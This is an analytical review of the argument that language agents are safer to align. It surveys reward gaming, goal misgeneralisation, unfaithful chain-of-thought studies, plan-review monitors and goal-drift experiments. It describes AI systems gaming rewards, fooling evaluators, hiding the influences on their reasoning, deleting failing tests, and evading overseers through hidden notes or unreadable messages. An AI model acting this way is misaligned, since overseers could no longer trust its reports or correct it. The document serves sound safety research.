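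They are concerned with artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which they mean an agent that can create and effectively pursue complex long-term plans for a wide range of goals. A misalignment catastrophe is one that happens because people lose control of such a system. They set aside catastrophes that people cause on purpose.

### The argument in steps

1. Systems trained by reward are hard to align for three reasons: the reward may not capture what the designers want, the system may learn the wrong goal even from a correct reward, and nobody can read how it reaches its decisions.
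2. A language agent receives its goal as a sentence, which its model interprets with common sense, so nobody has to express the goal as a reward.
3. A sentence can distinguish an end from the means to it, so the agent won't start to value the means for their own sake.
4. The agent stores its beliefs, desires and plans as sentences, and the scaffold makes those sentences guide what it does, so people can explain its conduct and catch dangerous plans.
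5. Language agents are therefore easier to align than systems trained by reward (from 1 to 4).
6. If AGI is possible at all, developers can build it as a language agent, and they probably will.
7. The rise of language agents therefore makes a misalignment catastrophe much less likely (from 5 and 6).

The argument doesn't require that agents really have beliefs. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini say that it is enough for an agent to behave as though it had them, so a reader who sides with Searle about the Chinese room can still accept every step. But whatever the right theory of belief is, the argument fails if the sentences in the files don't predict what the agent does.

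### Goals in words instead of rewards

Popov and colleagues wanted to train an agent to stack red Lego bricks on blue ones. They rewarded it for the height of the red brick's underside, since a stacked brick sits higher than one on the table. The agent learned to flip the red brick over, which raised its underside without stacking it. In another case, developers rewarded an agent in a boat race for hitting targets along the course. It circled in a small lagoon, hitting the same targets repeatedly, and never finished the race.

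Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini point out that nobody would have to design such a reward for a language agent. A developer would instead write "Put the red Legos on top of the blue Legos", and a model like GPT-4 would not treat flipping a brick over as a way to do that. The developer would add limits in the same way, for example "Do not harm humans".

This is an advantage over the Lego robot. The debugging agent's user can write "make the tests pass without changing the tests", which rules out a shortcut that a simple reward for passing tests would encourage. But a model can understand a sentence without being guided by it, and the model that interprets the goal was also trained partly with rewards. The paper itself mentions that models trained on human ratings tend to tell users what they seem to want to hear. It also describes an agent that was supposed to grasp a ball but learned to hold its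 arm between the ball and the camera, which fooled the people scoring it.

So the reward function has moved from the agent's task to the model's training. This was a considerable improvement in 2023, because developers then mostly rewarded models for good replies, without any particular agent's task in mind. The improvement is smaller now that developers reward models for finishing long tasks inside an agent loop.

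### Keys and chests

An agent can also learn the wrong goal from a correct reward. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to open chests with keys in an environment with many chests and few keys, so collecting a key was nearly always worthwhile. When they moved the agent to an environment with many keys and few chests, it pursued keys as a goal in themselves, alongside opening chests.

Training an agent to reach a goal also rewards the reliable means of reaching it, so the agent can come to want both. An agent that uses keys to open things might come to want the keys themselves, which would be harmless. But power and resources are useful for almost any goal, and an agent that came to want them for their own sake would be dangerous.

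According to Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, a language agent whose goal is to open chests, and which knows that keys open them, will collect only as many keys as it needs. One reader of an early version of their paper put a similar case to GPT-4. After the reader made clear that any key would open any chest but would work only once, GPT-4 described taking only two keys. This tested only what the model says it would do, which is easier to get right than leaving extra keys alone during a long task.

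Written instructions can also settle cases that training leaves open. In another experiment by Langosco and colleagues, an agent learned to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze and then had to choose between a red diagonal line and a yellow gem. It tended to choose the gem. Its training had not determined whether colour or shape mattered. A user can tell a language agent which one matters, provided the user has noticed that there are two possibilities. Often nobody has noticed, and the agent has to guess what the user meant. It will probably guess better than the maze agent did, because its model was trained on a great deal of text about what people usually want.

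But the paper's own survey of the problem includes a language model. OpenAI trained InstructGPT to give helpful answers to harmless questions, but when someone asked it how to steal without getting caught, it explained how. It seemed to have learned to be helpful whether or not the result was harmful. This is the same kind of mistake as collecting too many keys, and it occurred in the kind of model used in language agents. An agent could therefore distinguish means from ends in its plans while a goal its model had wrongly learned affected every plan.

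### Conduct that people can explain

Commentators took the Go program AlphaGo's 37th move in a famous match for a mistake, but it turned out to be pivotal. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini find this sort of behaviour worrying because people cannot easily predict a system that doesn't act on reasons they recognize, and it may defeat them in ways they never considered. By contrast, they argue, people can look up what a language agent wants, believes and plans to do.

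They concede that the approach may make little progress on understanding neural networks, but they argue that it offers a way around the problem. To explain how, they borrow a distinction between personal and subpersonal processes. If a woman takes an umbrella because she expects rain and wants to stay dry, her belief and desire are at the personal level, since they belong to her as a whole. The firing of her neurons is subpersonal, and we can understand why she took the umbrella without being able to read it. In a language agent, the stored sentences are at the personal level and the computation in the model's network is subpersonal. Copying a human brain neuron by neuron would also produce an AI whose conduct we could explain, but they suggest that copying the pattern of beliefs, desires and plans is much easier.

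The comparison works well as long as the model resembles a set of neurons. No neuron has a plan of its own that could covertly shape the woman's reasons. Critics worry that a large model could have such a plan, and calling the model subpersonal doesn't settle whether it could.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini also claim that the pros and cons GPT-4 would list for a plan, if asked, would reliably match the changes it would make to the plan in different circumstances. This claim is testable, but the paper doesn't report a test.

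Even a correct explanation of an agent's conduct doesn't make the conduct safe. The paper describes a hypothetical language agent in charge of a submersible that mines the seabed, out of contact with its overseers. The agent finds an unknown and apparently intelligent form of life that the mining harms. The authors accept that the agent might well carry on mining, though they think a person might too. They expect that it would at least behave interpretably, since it would still write out its reasons, but nobody could read those reasons until afterwards. Their other suggestion, an automatic monitor on board, might help.

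### From 10% to 0.05% or 1.9%

In a 2021 report, Joe Carlsmith estimated the risk from AI systems that seek power by multiplying the probabilities of a series of steps. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini use his last four steps, which assume that somebody develops AGI. They judge that language agents reduce the probabilities of the first and third of these four steps "very substantially" and of the second "moderately". They then convert these judgments into numbers in two ways. Each probability in the table assumes that the steps above it have happened.

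| Step | Carlsmith | Large cuts | Modest cuts |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI that is unlikely to seek power is much harder to build than AGI that performs similarly without that safeguard | 0.4 | 0.04 | 0.2 |
| Some AGI systems meet inputs that lead them to seek power | 0.65 | 0.325 | 0.49 |
| They gain enough power to disempower humanity permanently | 0.4 | 0.04 | 0.2 |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
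| All four | about 10% | about 0.05% | about 1.9% |

The multiplication is correct, but no calculation in the paper produces the figure in its summary, which says that the probability should fall by about a factor of ten. The large cuts reduce it by a factor of 10 × 2 × 10 = 200, and the modest cuts reduce it by a factor of only about 5.

The multipliers are also judgements. Nobody counted how often language agents sought power, or how often an overseer caught them. The authors say they find precise probabilities difficult to assign and offer the figures for concreteness. A small change in the judgements makes a large difference to the totals. The cut in the third row depends on how easily people could detect and disable an agent that writes down its plans. If the files didn't help with that, the third probability would stay at 0.4, and the totals would be about 0.5% and 3.7%.

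There is a further difficulty with the lower figure. It is meant to cover all AGI, including any that isn't built as a language agent. If q is the probability that AGI takes the form of a language agent, and other designs are as risky as Carlsmith thought, then:

```
total risk = q · (risk from language agents) + (1 − q) · 9.9%
```

Even if language agents carried no risk, q would have to be at least 99.5% for the total to be as low as 0.05%, and at least 81% for it to be as low as 1.9%. The authors say their estimates already allow for how likely people are to deploy language agents. Their reasons for expecting deployment come nowhere near supporting 99.5%, though the 1.9% figure is easier to defend.

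### Beliefs that are not in the files

One reader of the early version doubted that a text file could capture everything that matters, because people act on beliefs and desires encoded in their synapses as well as on those they write down or say to themselves.

The reply was that, on the language-of-thought theory, people's access to their own beliefs also works through something like sentences. This may be right about people, but a language agent stores information in its weights as well as its files, and much of what it knows is in the weights. The debugging agent's file may not mention how dates work, or what people usually mean by "fix". This knowledge is mostly harmless, and writing it all down would be absurd. A desire held in the weights would be more worrying, because a person reading the files would have no reason to look for it.

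### A model with aims of its own

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini consider that possibility themselves. They imagine an advanced model, GPT-10, that has unexpectedly developed its own goals. When asked to plan a Valentine's Day party, it writes a plan that secretly serves those goals instead.

They think the model would find it very difficult to manipulate the agent. Nobody tells the model that its outputs drive an agent, so it has no incentive to mislead and can't tell how its answers would affect what the agent does. Its weights don't change while the agent runs, so it could pursue a long plan only by leaving itself notes in the agent's memory, which people can read. When readers pressed the point, they replied with a thought experiment in which the reader is GPT-4, answering all sorts of prompts from hundreds of thousands of users and forgetting each one. Now and then a prompt asks how someone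 with certain beliefs and desires would act. The model would have to work out that this prompt came from an agent able to act in the world, devise a way to manipulate it, and store the plan where a later call would find it but an overseer would not.

That is a fair description of Smallville, where the prompts asked what a character would do next, but not of AutoGPT, which the paper also counts as a language agent. AutoGPT's prompt listed the commands that GPT-4 could issue, so no deduction was needed.

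A model might also recognize the loop without being told. One reader noted that a prompt in such a system may list several failed approaches to a problem, with the reason each failed, and that these may be exactly the ones the model would have tried first. That would be a strong hint that they came from earlier calls to the same model.

The model may not need to store a plan either. Suppose training has left it inclined to delete failing tests. Every call uses the same weights, so any call that sees a test that keeps failing can come up with the idea of deleting it, without a note from an earlier call. The memory file would show nothing suspicious until the tests were gone, although a log of commands would show the deletion.

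In another exchange, under an online version of Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's paper, a reader argued that training a model on human ratings of fairly long tasks in effect tells it that it is the foundation of an agent, and gives it a reason to steer. The reply was that a model trained to act as an agent and then left to operate in the world is "something quite different from a language agent". Some ways of building these systems may be unsafe, but the paper claims only that others are safer. This reply saves the argument by limiting it to agents whose models were not trained to act as agents. Many of the agents in use in 2026 are scaffolds around models trained to work in the loop, and it is doubtful how much of the argument still applies to them.

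Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini also propose precautions in case their argument is wrong. Developers could keep a model no more capable than GPT-4 as the reasoner and improve the agent's memory and tools instead. They could also use GPT-4 to grade a stronger model's plans for danger, or let the agent act only if, say, ten copies of the model recommended the same plan. Developers have not followed the first suggestion, and today's agents use models far more capable than GPT-4.

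### Words that do not mean what they appear to mean

One reader objected to the paper with a case similar to the scaffold that negates every sentence before saving it. In the reader's version, BabyAGI's task queue stores the opposite of each task and restores the original when the task is retrieved.

The authors replied that stored sentences don't need to have their ordinary meanings. They said each language agent has a translation function, a rule that gives the meaning of each stored sentence for that agent, and that people can recover this rule from the agent's architecture. Here the rule is to remove the negation, and anyone can find it in the code.

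This fully answers the case of the reversed queue, because the oddity is in the scaffold. If the oddity is in how the model processes a phrase, the translation also depends on the weights, and an inspector would have to find the problem by experiment rather than by reading the code.

Fowler worried about this kind of case, in which the model interprets a phrase differently from a human reader although nothing in the system is trying to deceive anyone. Researchers had already found strings of text that made some models in the GPT-3 family behave bizarrely, though more recent models did not share those particular faults. Harmful text in the training data might also link an innocent topic to bad behaviour. For example, Fowler imagined a prompt whose references to Renaissance Italy set off Machiavellian scheming. He spent a few hours looking for prompts of this kind that a casual observer would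 miss, and reported finding none. His evidence shows that such misreadings are possible, but not that they are common or would do much harm.

Ordinary ambiguity is a more familiar problem. Fowler repeats a story from Dan Neidle about an AutoGPT agent that was asked only to find people advertising tax avoidance schemes. It found them and then tried to report them to the UK tax authority. The agent understood the words of the request but guessed how far the request went, as people often do when they follow each other's instructions.

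Fowler stressed that readable parts also have a drawback, since the agent can find and edit a clearly labelled goal file as easily as an overseer can. An agent that can write its own tools might also rewrite its own instructions. And because people freely copy and modify these programs, he expected people to spread whichever versions worked best, with little regard for how clear the files were.

### Three ways around the readable channel

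Paul Colognese, who looked at AutoGPT-like systems in the same period, asked when an overseer could rely on reading the messages passed between model calls. He assumed that a single call could not successfully pursue an objective by itself, because that takes feedback from the world and adjustment over many steps. Information about the objective therefore has to pass between calls through some channel, and by default that channel contains English. He saw three ways this could fail.

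The information might not pass through the channel. Colognese thought this unlikely for an agent that achieves anything, because of his assumption about single calls, but that assumption looks weaker if each call in a series would produce the same objective from the same weights.

A scaffolded system's messages might take a form that people can't read, because that form is more efficient. GPT-4 already seemed able to compress a prompt into a string that looked like nonsense and expand it again. Colognese saw no reason for an ordinary scaffolded system to do this by default, but if developers optimized the whole system for performance, its messages could become shorter and stranger. He suspected that scaffolded systems would need that kind of optimization to stay competitive.

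A model might also hide its objective on purpose. If the model is deceptive in general, perhaps because of its training, the developer has a problem with or without a scaffold. If an unlucky prompt has only led it to play a deceptive character, Colognese thought the deception would be hard to keep up, because the character lasts for just one call to the model. To continue, it would have to solve an alignment problem of its own by writing a message that looks innocent to the overseer but brings back a character with the same aims on the next call.

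Outsiders can also lose access to an agent's reasoning simply because of the form it is kept in. When GPT-6 Astra played ARC-AGI-3 with the Provider Adapter, its earlier reasoning passed from one request to the next in a form that ARC Prize could not read. Even if nobody had hidden anything from the developer, an outside inspector with the full transcript would have lacked the part that explained the moves.

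### Reviewing a plan before the agent acts

Herd proposed using the readable text to check an agent's plans. *Internal independent review for language model agent* describes an agent whose top-level goals include safety goals in plain words. Herd thought the most important of these was corrigibility, a willingness to accept correction. Before the agent carries out a plan, the scaffold makes a new call to the model with the plan and the goals but none of the conversation that led to them. It prompts the model to say how the plan could fail and what its worst side effect might be. In further calls, the model estimates how likely those outcomes are, and ordinary code averages the estimates. If the danger is above a set limit, the agent has to revise the plan or ask a person.

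The debugging agent might plan to delete a folder of old test data and run the suite again. A call made after forty turns on the failure might accept this as the next step. A new call, prompted for the worst possible side effect, is more likely to identify that another program uses the folder.

Herd expected developers to adopt such reviews because they already have a reason to check whether plans will work, and checking safety at the same time takes little extra effort. He also thought a hostile plan would have difficulty succeeding, because the call that produced it would have to get it past a whole system of other calls.

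How hard it is for a dangerous plan to get past several reviewers depends on whether they make different mistakes. If each reviewer missed 20% of dangerous plans and their errors were independent, all five would miss the same plan about once in 3,000 times (0.2⁵ = 0.00032). But copies of one model have the same weights and therefore many of the same blind spots. If every copy missed the same one in ten dangerous plans, at least one in ten would get through however many copies reviewed them. Using different models helps if they don't share the blind spot. The same reasoning applies to the proposal that ten copies should agree.

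Extra reviewers also block good plans. If each wrongly rejects 5% of them and a single veto is enough, five reviewers will stop about 23% (1 − 0.95⁵). Herd recognized that too many vetoes would tempt developers to weaken the review. He also noted that a plan might contain text that sways the reviewer, such as a claim that it is very safe and beneficial. An agent might also faithfully pursue its goals while understanding them differently from the person who wrote them. He did not think internal review was reliable enough to let an agent run unsupervised. He wanted people to read the record too, with help from other AI systems, because a useful plan might take hundreds to millions of model calls.

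His later *System 2 Alignment* extends the review to changes in the agent's own files. An agent might conclude that "person" means any sapient being, which would alter what "do not harm people" requires without changing the goal's wording. Or it might adopt the subgoal of keeping its plan secret. A review before each change to goals or memory could catch both. Herd argues that this would work to some degree even if the agent's written reasoning were unfaithful, because a separate model call can evaluate the proposed action directly. This makes review more robust than only reading the agent's written reasoning. For example, a reviewer can flag a command to delete the tests without knowing why the agent issued it. Review helps less when each command looks harmless but the purpose behind them is harmful.

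### Whether people will build the safer design, and who will use it

One reader granted that language agents might be safer but doubted that developers would keep to that design, because a less safe one might work better or make more money. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini expect language agents to spread because they plan better than rival systems, people can instruct them in ordinary language, customers and governments prefer systems they can understand, and the safety benefits will attract investment.

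They have done well on the first two points, since agents built around language models are now widely used. But the demand for performance that made these agents popular also led developers to train their models in the loop. The paper partly predicted this. It warned that language agents might struggle with tasks that need practice and experiment, which would draw investment back to reinforcement learning, and it suggested confining such learning to modules for narrow tasks. Developers have instead used reinforcement learning on the central model, which interprets the goal and writes the plan.

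Inchul Yum accepted in 2024 that language agents are easier to align, but argued that progress on alignment probably makes the world less safe overall, because an agent that reliably does what it is told is also more useful to a criminal. Kirk-Giannini, in *Is Alignment Unsafe?*, agrees that there may be a trade-off but finds the argument incomplete. Many of the harms Yum lists, such as wider surveillance, depend on advances in computer vision and language models that are coming anyway, so Kirk-Giannini argues that they shouldn't count against alignment in particular. The list also leaves out a misalignment catastrophe, which language agents are supposed to prevent. Yum says that misaligned systems often fail harmlessly, for example by mistranslating a name, but Kirk-Giannini replies that people who fear a catastrophe have much more capable systems in mind.

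He shows that Yum has not proved the pessimistic conclusion, but nobody in the exchange estimates how much misuse would increase, and the figures of 0.05% and 1.9% do not account for it.

### The facts the argument needs

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini agreed, in reply to a reader, that their safety claims would need empirical testing. The argument relies on at least eight factual premises, each of which could be checked for a particular agent or, for the last premise, for the industry.

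| Premise | A way to check it |
|---|---|
| The model gives a written goal its ordinary meaning, even in unfamiliar situations. | Set tasks in which a literal or convenient reading would pay, and compare the agent's conduct with what people say the goal meant. |
| The stored sentences cause what the agent does. | Change one stored belief or goal and see whether its conduct changes to match. |
| The weights hold no important goals that are missing from the files. | Run the same model with different goal files and scaffolds, and look for tendencies that persist. |
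| The model has no idea that its output drives an agent. | Read the prompts, and test whether the model can tell an agent's prompt from an ordinary question. |
| Training has not rewarded the model for results that conflict with the written goal. | Examine the training tasks and how the developer scored them, especially those with shortcuts. |
| What passes between calls is plain language. | Look for unreadable material, then reword the notes without changing their meaning and see whether performance drops. |
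| Someone, or some program, will notice a dangerous plan in time to stop it. | Plant dangerous plans in the record and count how many the overseers catch before the agent acts. |
| Developers of the most capable systems will choose this design. | Find out what those systems store as text and how their developers train the models. |

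## Whether the written text drives what the agent does

People who call a language agent interpretable may be making any of three claims about its written goals, notes and reasoning. One is that the text is readable, meaning that a person can understand it. Another is that it is effective, meaning that changing its content would change the agent's action to match. The most demanding is that it is complete, meaning that it omits nothing important to the action.

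Suppose the debugging agent's notes contain the sentence "I am rewriting the date function so that all the tests pass." Anyone can read this sentence. If it is also effective, replacing "date" with "export" should send the agent to a different function. If the notes are complete, no unmentioned habit, such as a tendency to delete tests that keep failing, is influencing the edits. The argument that written beliefs and desires make an agent safer requires the notes to be readable, effective and complete, but opening the file confirms only that they are readable.

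### An experiment for each claim

Researchers could test whether notes are readable by giving them to several people who haven't seen what the agent did and comparing their interpretations. They could also reword the notes without changing their meaning and check whether the agent acts differently, which would show that the original wording carried something those readers missed.

Researchers can test whether written text drives an agent's behavior by editing the text. In the protocol described in *Breaking the Chain* (2026), a model writes a checklist or rubric and then makes a decision. The researchers change the checklist so that a different decision becomes correct, leave the original question alone, and see whether the decision changes. *Plans Fade Fast* (2026) compares a model's internal activity with and without its written plan in the history, and warns that removing the plan also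 shortens the history and shifts the position of everything after it. To isolate the effect of the plan's content, researchers would also need to run controls that replace the plan with filler of the same length or shuffle its steps.

To test whether the text is complete, researchers change something else, such as a hint in the prompt or a habit instilled in training. If this changes the agent's action, they check whether the text mentions it. A single omission shows that the text is incomplete, but even repeated successes can't prove that it is complete, because each test covers only an influence that someone thought to plant.

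Text can be effective without being complete because it has causes as well as effects:

```
rest of the prompt, weights  →  written reasoning  →  action
```

A model might read a stray code comment blaming the date function for every bug, write a plausible technical argument against the function without mentioning the comment, and then edit the function because of that argument. Changing the argument would change what the agent does, so the argument does affect its actions. But someone reading the argument would not learn about the comment.

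### Influences that the reasoning left out

In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 multiple-choice questions with a bias planted in the prompt. In one version the user mentioned a preferred answer, and in another the correct answer to every worked example was (A). The models often switched to the biased answer and gave a plausible argument for it that didn't mention the bias. Accuracy fell by as much as 36 percentage points across 13 types of task.

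Tamera Lanham and colleagues tested effectiveness the same year by truncating, paraphrasing or inserting a mistake into a model's reasoning before it answered. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) summarizes their finding that models could still reach the correct answer after such truncations and errors. Models relied on the reasoning much more on some tasks than on others, and on most tasks larger models relied on it less. A model may keep its answer because it noticed the inserted mistake and corrected it, so an unchanged answer doesn't always mean that the model ignored its reasoning. Paraphrasing made little difference to accuracy, which is some evidence against the idea that the wording carries hidden information.

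Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini gave two reasons for not being strongly moved by Turpin's result. They said that nobody would give the model inside a language agent a biased prompt. They had also tried similar prompts on GPT-4, and it did not produce incorrect answers or reasoning.

The paper gives no sample size for this informal test, and the test doesn't show whether GPT-4 would report an influence on its answers. If the bias didn't change those answers, there was no influence to report. Answering the question required a bias that did change them. The paper's other reason is even weaker, because an agent's prompt fills up with web pages, retrieved notes and the output of earlier calls, any of which can contain an unintended bias.

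Later work found omissions in newer models too. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for them without planting any hints. One sign is that a model gives the same answer to contradictory questions. For example, it may agree that one river is longer than another and then, in a separate conversation, agree that it is shorter, giving a different argument each time. Models trained to reason at length did better but were not entirely faithful. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes a comparison in which three such models were substantially more faithful than ordinary ones, although the comparison used only one kind of hint on one set of questions.

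Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) measured how often reasoning models mention using a hint. The researchers asked each question with and without a hint. The six kinds of hint included a user's opinion, an answer hidden in the file's metadata, and a message offering an answer obtained without authorization. When a hint changed the model's answer, the researchers checked whether the reasoning mentioned it. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%.

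In a second experiment, more directly relevant to agents that learn by reinforcement, the researchers trained models in six environments where a hint pointed to a wrong answer that earned the reward. The models learned to exploit the hint on more than 99% of prompts, but in five of the environments they mentioned it less than 2% of the time. Their written reasoning therefore almost always left out a strong and simple reason for their answers. The researchers caution that the models could answer these questions without written reasoning, so the results may not carry over to tasks that require it.

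### When the agent needs its reasoning

Some tasks take more steps than a model can carry out in one forward pass, so the model has to write down intermediate results, which a person can also read. This is the main reason to expect written reasoning to be more informative on hard tasks than on multiple-choice questions.

Mouseli and Moayedi (2026), in *Computation, Not Memory*, tested this on an agent that manages files. The agent must move every unlocked log file into an archive and never touch a locked one. It learns at the start which files are locked. Later messages report that a file's lock has changed, but not whether the file is now locked or unlocked. If a file starts out locked and its lock changes twice, it is locked again, and the agent has to work this out from the history.

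The researchers used two small models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B, whose written reasoning they could switch off without changing the weights. Without reasoning, 22.8% of Qwen3-8B's attempts to move or delete a file broke the rule, compared with about 2% when it reasoned before each command. For Qwen3.5-9B, reasoning lowered the rate from 15.2% to between 3.4% and 4.8%. In a separate test on saved histories, they replaced the reasoning with an equally long row of dots, and the benefit disappeared. The content of the reasoning therefore mattered, not just the extra computation from more tokens.

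They then paired histories that differed only in whether one file was locked, and swapped the reasoning within each pair. The table shows how often Qwen3-8B moved that file, out of 114 pairs.

| Reasoning supplied | File is locked | File is unlocked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 18 |
| Written for the locked version | 0 | 2 at most |
| Written for the unlocked version | 43 | 45 |

The model followed the reasoning even when the history in the same prompt contradicted it, which is strong evidence that the reasoning influenced what the model did. Once the reasoning was fixed, changing the history made almost no difference to whether the model moved the file, so for that decision the reasoning was also a nearly complete account of the final step to the command. It might still have left out something that shaped the reasoning itself, as in Turpin's experiment.

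When Mouseli and Moayedi edited only the sentences about whether the file was locked, the model's decision to move it changed in just one pair. The command seems to have depended more on the conclusion and plan in the reasoning than on the stated fact. An overseer who corrects one false belief in an agent's reasoning may therefore find that the agent still acts on the argument built on it.

In a harder version, where the lock had changed once since the start, swapping the reasoning still redirected Qwen3-8B but had little effect on Qwen3.5-9B. Both models are small and come from the same developer. The researchers did not test whether a monitor could predict violations by reading the reasoning.

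*The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) found a similar pattern in a simulated grid. Editing the reasoning strongly redirected the agent's preferences between actions, while editing an internal representation that predicted how decisive the agent would be had much less effect. But the preferences settled well before the reasoning ended, and changes in whether the agent's explicit beliefs were correct accounted for only a small share of its changes of mind. The later part of such reasoning may mostly justify a choice the agent has already made.

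### Notes and lessons from earlier work

The text store holds material the agent wrote before its present situation arose. Mouseli and Moayedi tested an ideal version of the store by inserting an accurate table of every file's location and lock status just before the command. On these difficult saved histories, Qwen3-8B broke the rule in 49% of its attempts with no help, 32% with the table and 6% with its own reasoning. Because the table also led it to attempt more moves, total violations didn't fall. Even with a true, readable belief in its context, the model often moved a file that the table listed as locked.

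Outdated notes could also lead the agent to make mistakes. In 75 test cases, the agent had correctly noted that a file was unlocked, and then an announced change locked it. Without new reasoning, Qwen3-8B moved the locked file in 10 cases when the researchers removed its notes and in 31 when they left them in. Someone who had read the outdated note would have predicted many of these mistakes. Reasoning just before acting reduced the number from 31 to 21, so it helped the agent respond to the change but did not make it reliable.

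In a larger study, *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested four systems that let agents reuse past experience. They used a range of models, on tasks that included web browsing, mathematics and the ALFWorld household game. The systems store two kinds of experience: full records of successful attempts, and short lessons that a model has drawn from past attempts. The researchers emptied the records, shuffled their steps or replaced them with records of unrelated tasks. They garbled the lessons or replaced them with irrelevant ones or meaningless symbols.

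Damaging the records usually lowered success rates considerably, but damaging the lessons usually made little difference, even in ReasoningBank, a system that supplies lessons without records. Removing ReasoningBank's lessons lowered its success on all four groups of web tasks, but replacing them with irrelevant lessons or symbols had little effect and sometimes helped slightly. The agent apparently benefited from having a block of text in that position, whatever it contained. The pattern also appeared in newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro, and in both small and larger versions of Qwen3.

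This result is awkward for an inspector, because a short lesson in plain English is the easiest part of the store to read. Zhao and colleagues suggest that many lessons are too vague to guide an action, that the model attends mostly to the current attempt, and that some tasks need no stored experience. On two sets of factual questions, damaging either kind of experience hardly affected performance, presumably because the model could already answer well enough without it.

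But success rates are a crude measure of influence, because two different lessons can lead an agent along different routes that succeed equally often. The researchers also examined web tasks on which an agent succeeded without lessons and failed with them. On shopping tasks, they attributed 45% of these failures by Gemini 2.5 Flash and 79% of those by Qwen3-32B to lessons that distracted the agent from the user's request. So the lessons did sometimes change what the agent did. The experiment shows that their content explains little of the average benefit, but it doesn't show that agents ignore them.

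Reflexion's lessons clearly helped in 2023, but they concerned the task the agent was about to retry and were specific enough to follow. Whether a stored lesson helps probably depends heavily on how closely it fits the agent's next decision.

### Goals that stay in the prompt while conduct changes

Goal drift is an agent's tendency to move away from its assigned goal over time. Arike, Donoway and colleagues studied it in *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (2025) by putting four models in charge of a simulated investment fund. The system prompt told the agent either to maximize profits or to minimize the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. Each available stock served only one of these goals, so every purchase showed which goal the agent was pursuing.

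In one setting, the agent managed the fund for 30 simulated quarters while news articles and emails pushed it towards the other goal. A pension trustee might complain about poor returns, for example, but no message directly ordered the agent to change its goal. In another, the agent's system prompt contained instructions to pursue profit until the fund reached a certain size and then switch to reducing emissions.

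The main score compares each run with a baseline run without pressure or an earlier goal. If φ is the share of the available budget that the agent invests in line with its assigned goal, then:

```
drift through action = max(0, φ in the baseline run − φ in the test run)
```

An agent that invests 80% of its budget correctly in the baseline run and 60% in the test run scores 0.2. A separate score for drift through inaction measures how much the agent still holds, after the switch, in stocks it should have sold.

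With a system prompt that only stated the goal, every model drifted. Scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 when the goal was profit and from 0.25 to 0.37 when it was lower emissions. Changing the prompt changed the agents' behavior. A stronger version, which called the goal the agent's "one and only goal" and told it to ignore the other consideration, removed most of the drift under pressure.

The stronger prompt was not enough to prevent drift when the agent had to switch goals. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after pursuing profit for only 16 quarters. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong stocks in 240 runs, though under the hardest conditions it kept a few that it should have sold. Across the models, failing to sell the wrong stocks was more common than buying them.

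The goal was still present, so the researchers looked for what was competing with it. When they replaced the profit-seeking phase with meaningless text of the same length, most of the drift disappeared, so distance from the goal sentence was not the main cause. When they replaced the agent's earlier replies with repeated nonsense, drift increased as the nonsense accumulated. They concluded that the agents were mainly continuing the pattern of their own past behaviour, although most of the supporting correlations were not statistically significant. If this is right, the text driving the agents was the long record of past trades, not the sentence labelled as their goal.

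At the end of each run, the researchers also asked the agent what its goal was. The models that drifted most were the most likely to state the wrong goal. GPT-4o mini did so in a large majority of runs, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet never did. Four models provide only limited evidence, but the result suggests an observer could have learned more by asking the agent than by rereading its instructions.

### Drift in newer models

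*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with newer models and a stronger prompt. All the models except GPT-4o mini, which was included for comparison, kept to their profit goal through 30 quarters of pressure, with only minor fluctuations.

Some of these models drifted when they took over a fund from GPT-4o mini with its record of bad trades still in the prompt. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued in the wrong direction. Claude Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning generally identified the right goal but had trouble acting on it. Only GPT-5.1 consistently resisted drift across all the fund experiments. A prompt containing such a record is biased in the way Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini thought language agents' prompts would not be, and this could easily happen whenever one model takes over another's files.

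Another of their experiments tested whether people can redirect an agent by editing its goal. After the agent had pursued profit for 15 quarters, the researchers rewrote the system prompt to make reducing emissions the goal. They did not announce the change, and the same model continued with its own history. The GPT and Gemini models switched immediately. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit, though Sonnet usually switched when it could reason first. A goal that contradicts everything a model has done so far might reasonably confuse it, but the result still shows that editing the written goal does not reliably change what the agent pursues.

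The researchers also placed a user's message with the opposite goal directly after the system prompt. GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.1 followed the system prompt in every run, while the Gemini models and standard Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually followed the user. Both groups of agents acted on a written goal, but an observer would have needed to know which goal each model prioritizes to predict what the agent would do.

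Some apparent drift came from an unclear prompt. When the prompt didn't make clear that the agent had to use its existing holdings as well as new money, GPT-5-mini often left old investments in place after taking over. It stopped doing so when the prompt stated this explicitly. Inherited drift was also weaker in a simulated emergency room, where the agent only had to put patients in order, so the stock-trading results may not apply well to other kinds of work.

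In ordinary programming, drift appears to be rare. *3D GameDev Arena* (2026) tested agents that build browser games over several hours and about a thousand model calls, with the scaffold condensing the context several times. Between 96% and 100% of their operations still served the assigned task, counting approved changes as part of the task. The agents followed their initial plans less closely. In the last quarter of large projects, GPT-6.1 Sol's adherence to its plan fell from 100% to 91.4%, though all its work still served the goal. Most of the unplanned work came from additions approved after the agent had written the plan. The goal was therefore a better guide to what the agent did than the initial plan, which could be out of date.

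These agents weren't under pressure to abandon their goal, so the result is reassuring about forgetting but not about conflicts. *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026) studied coding agents with a constraint in the system prompt and found that they broke some constraints much more readily than others. It lists the model's values, outside pressure and accumulated context as likely factors. If the values a model learned in training help determine which written rules it keeps, an observer can't predict its behavior from the rules alone.

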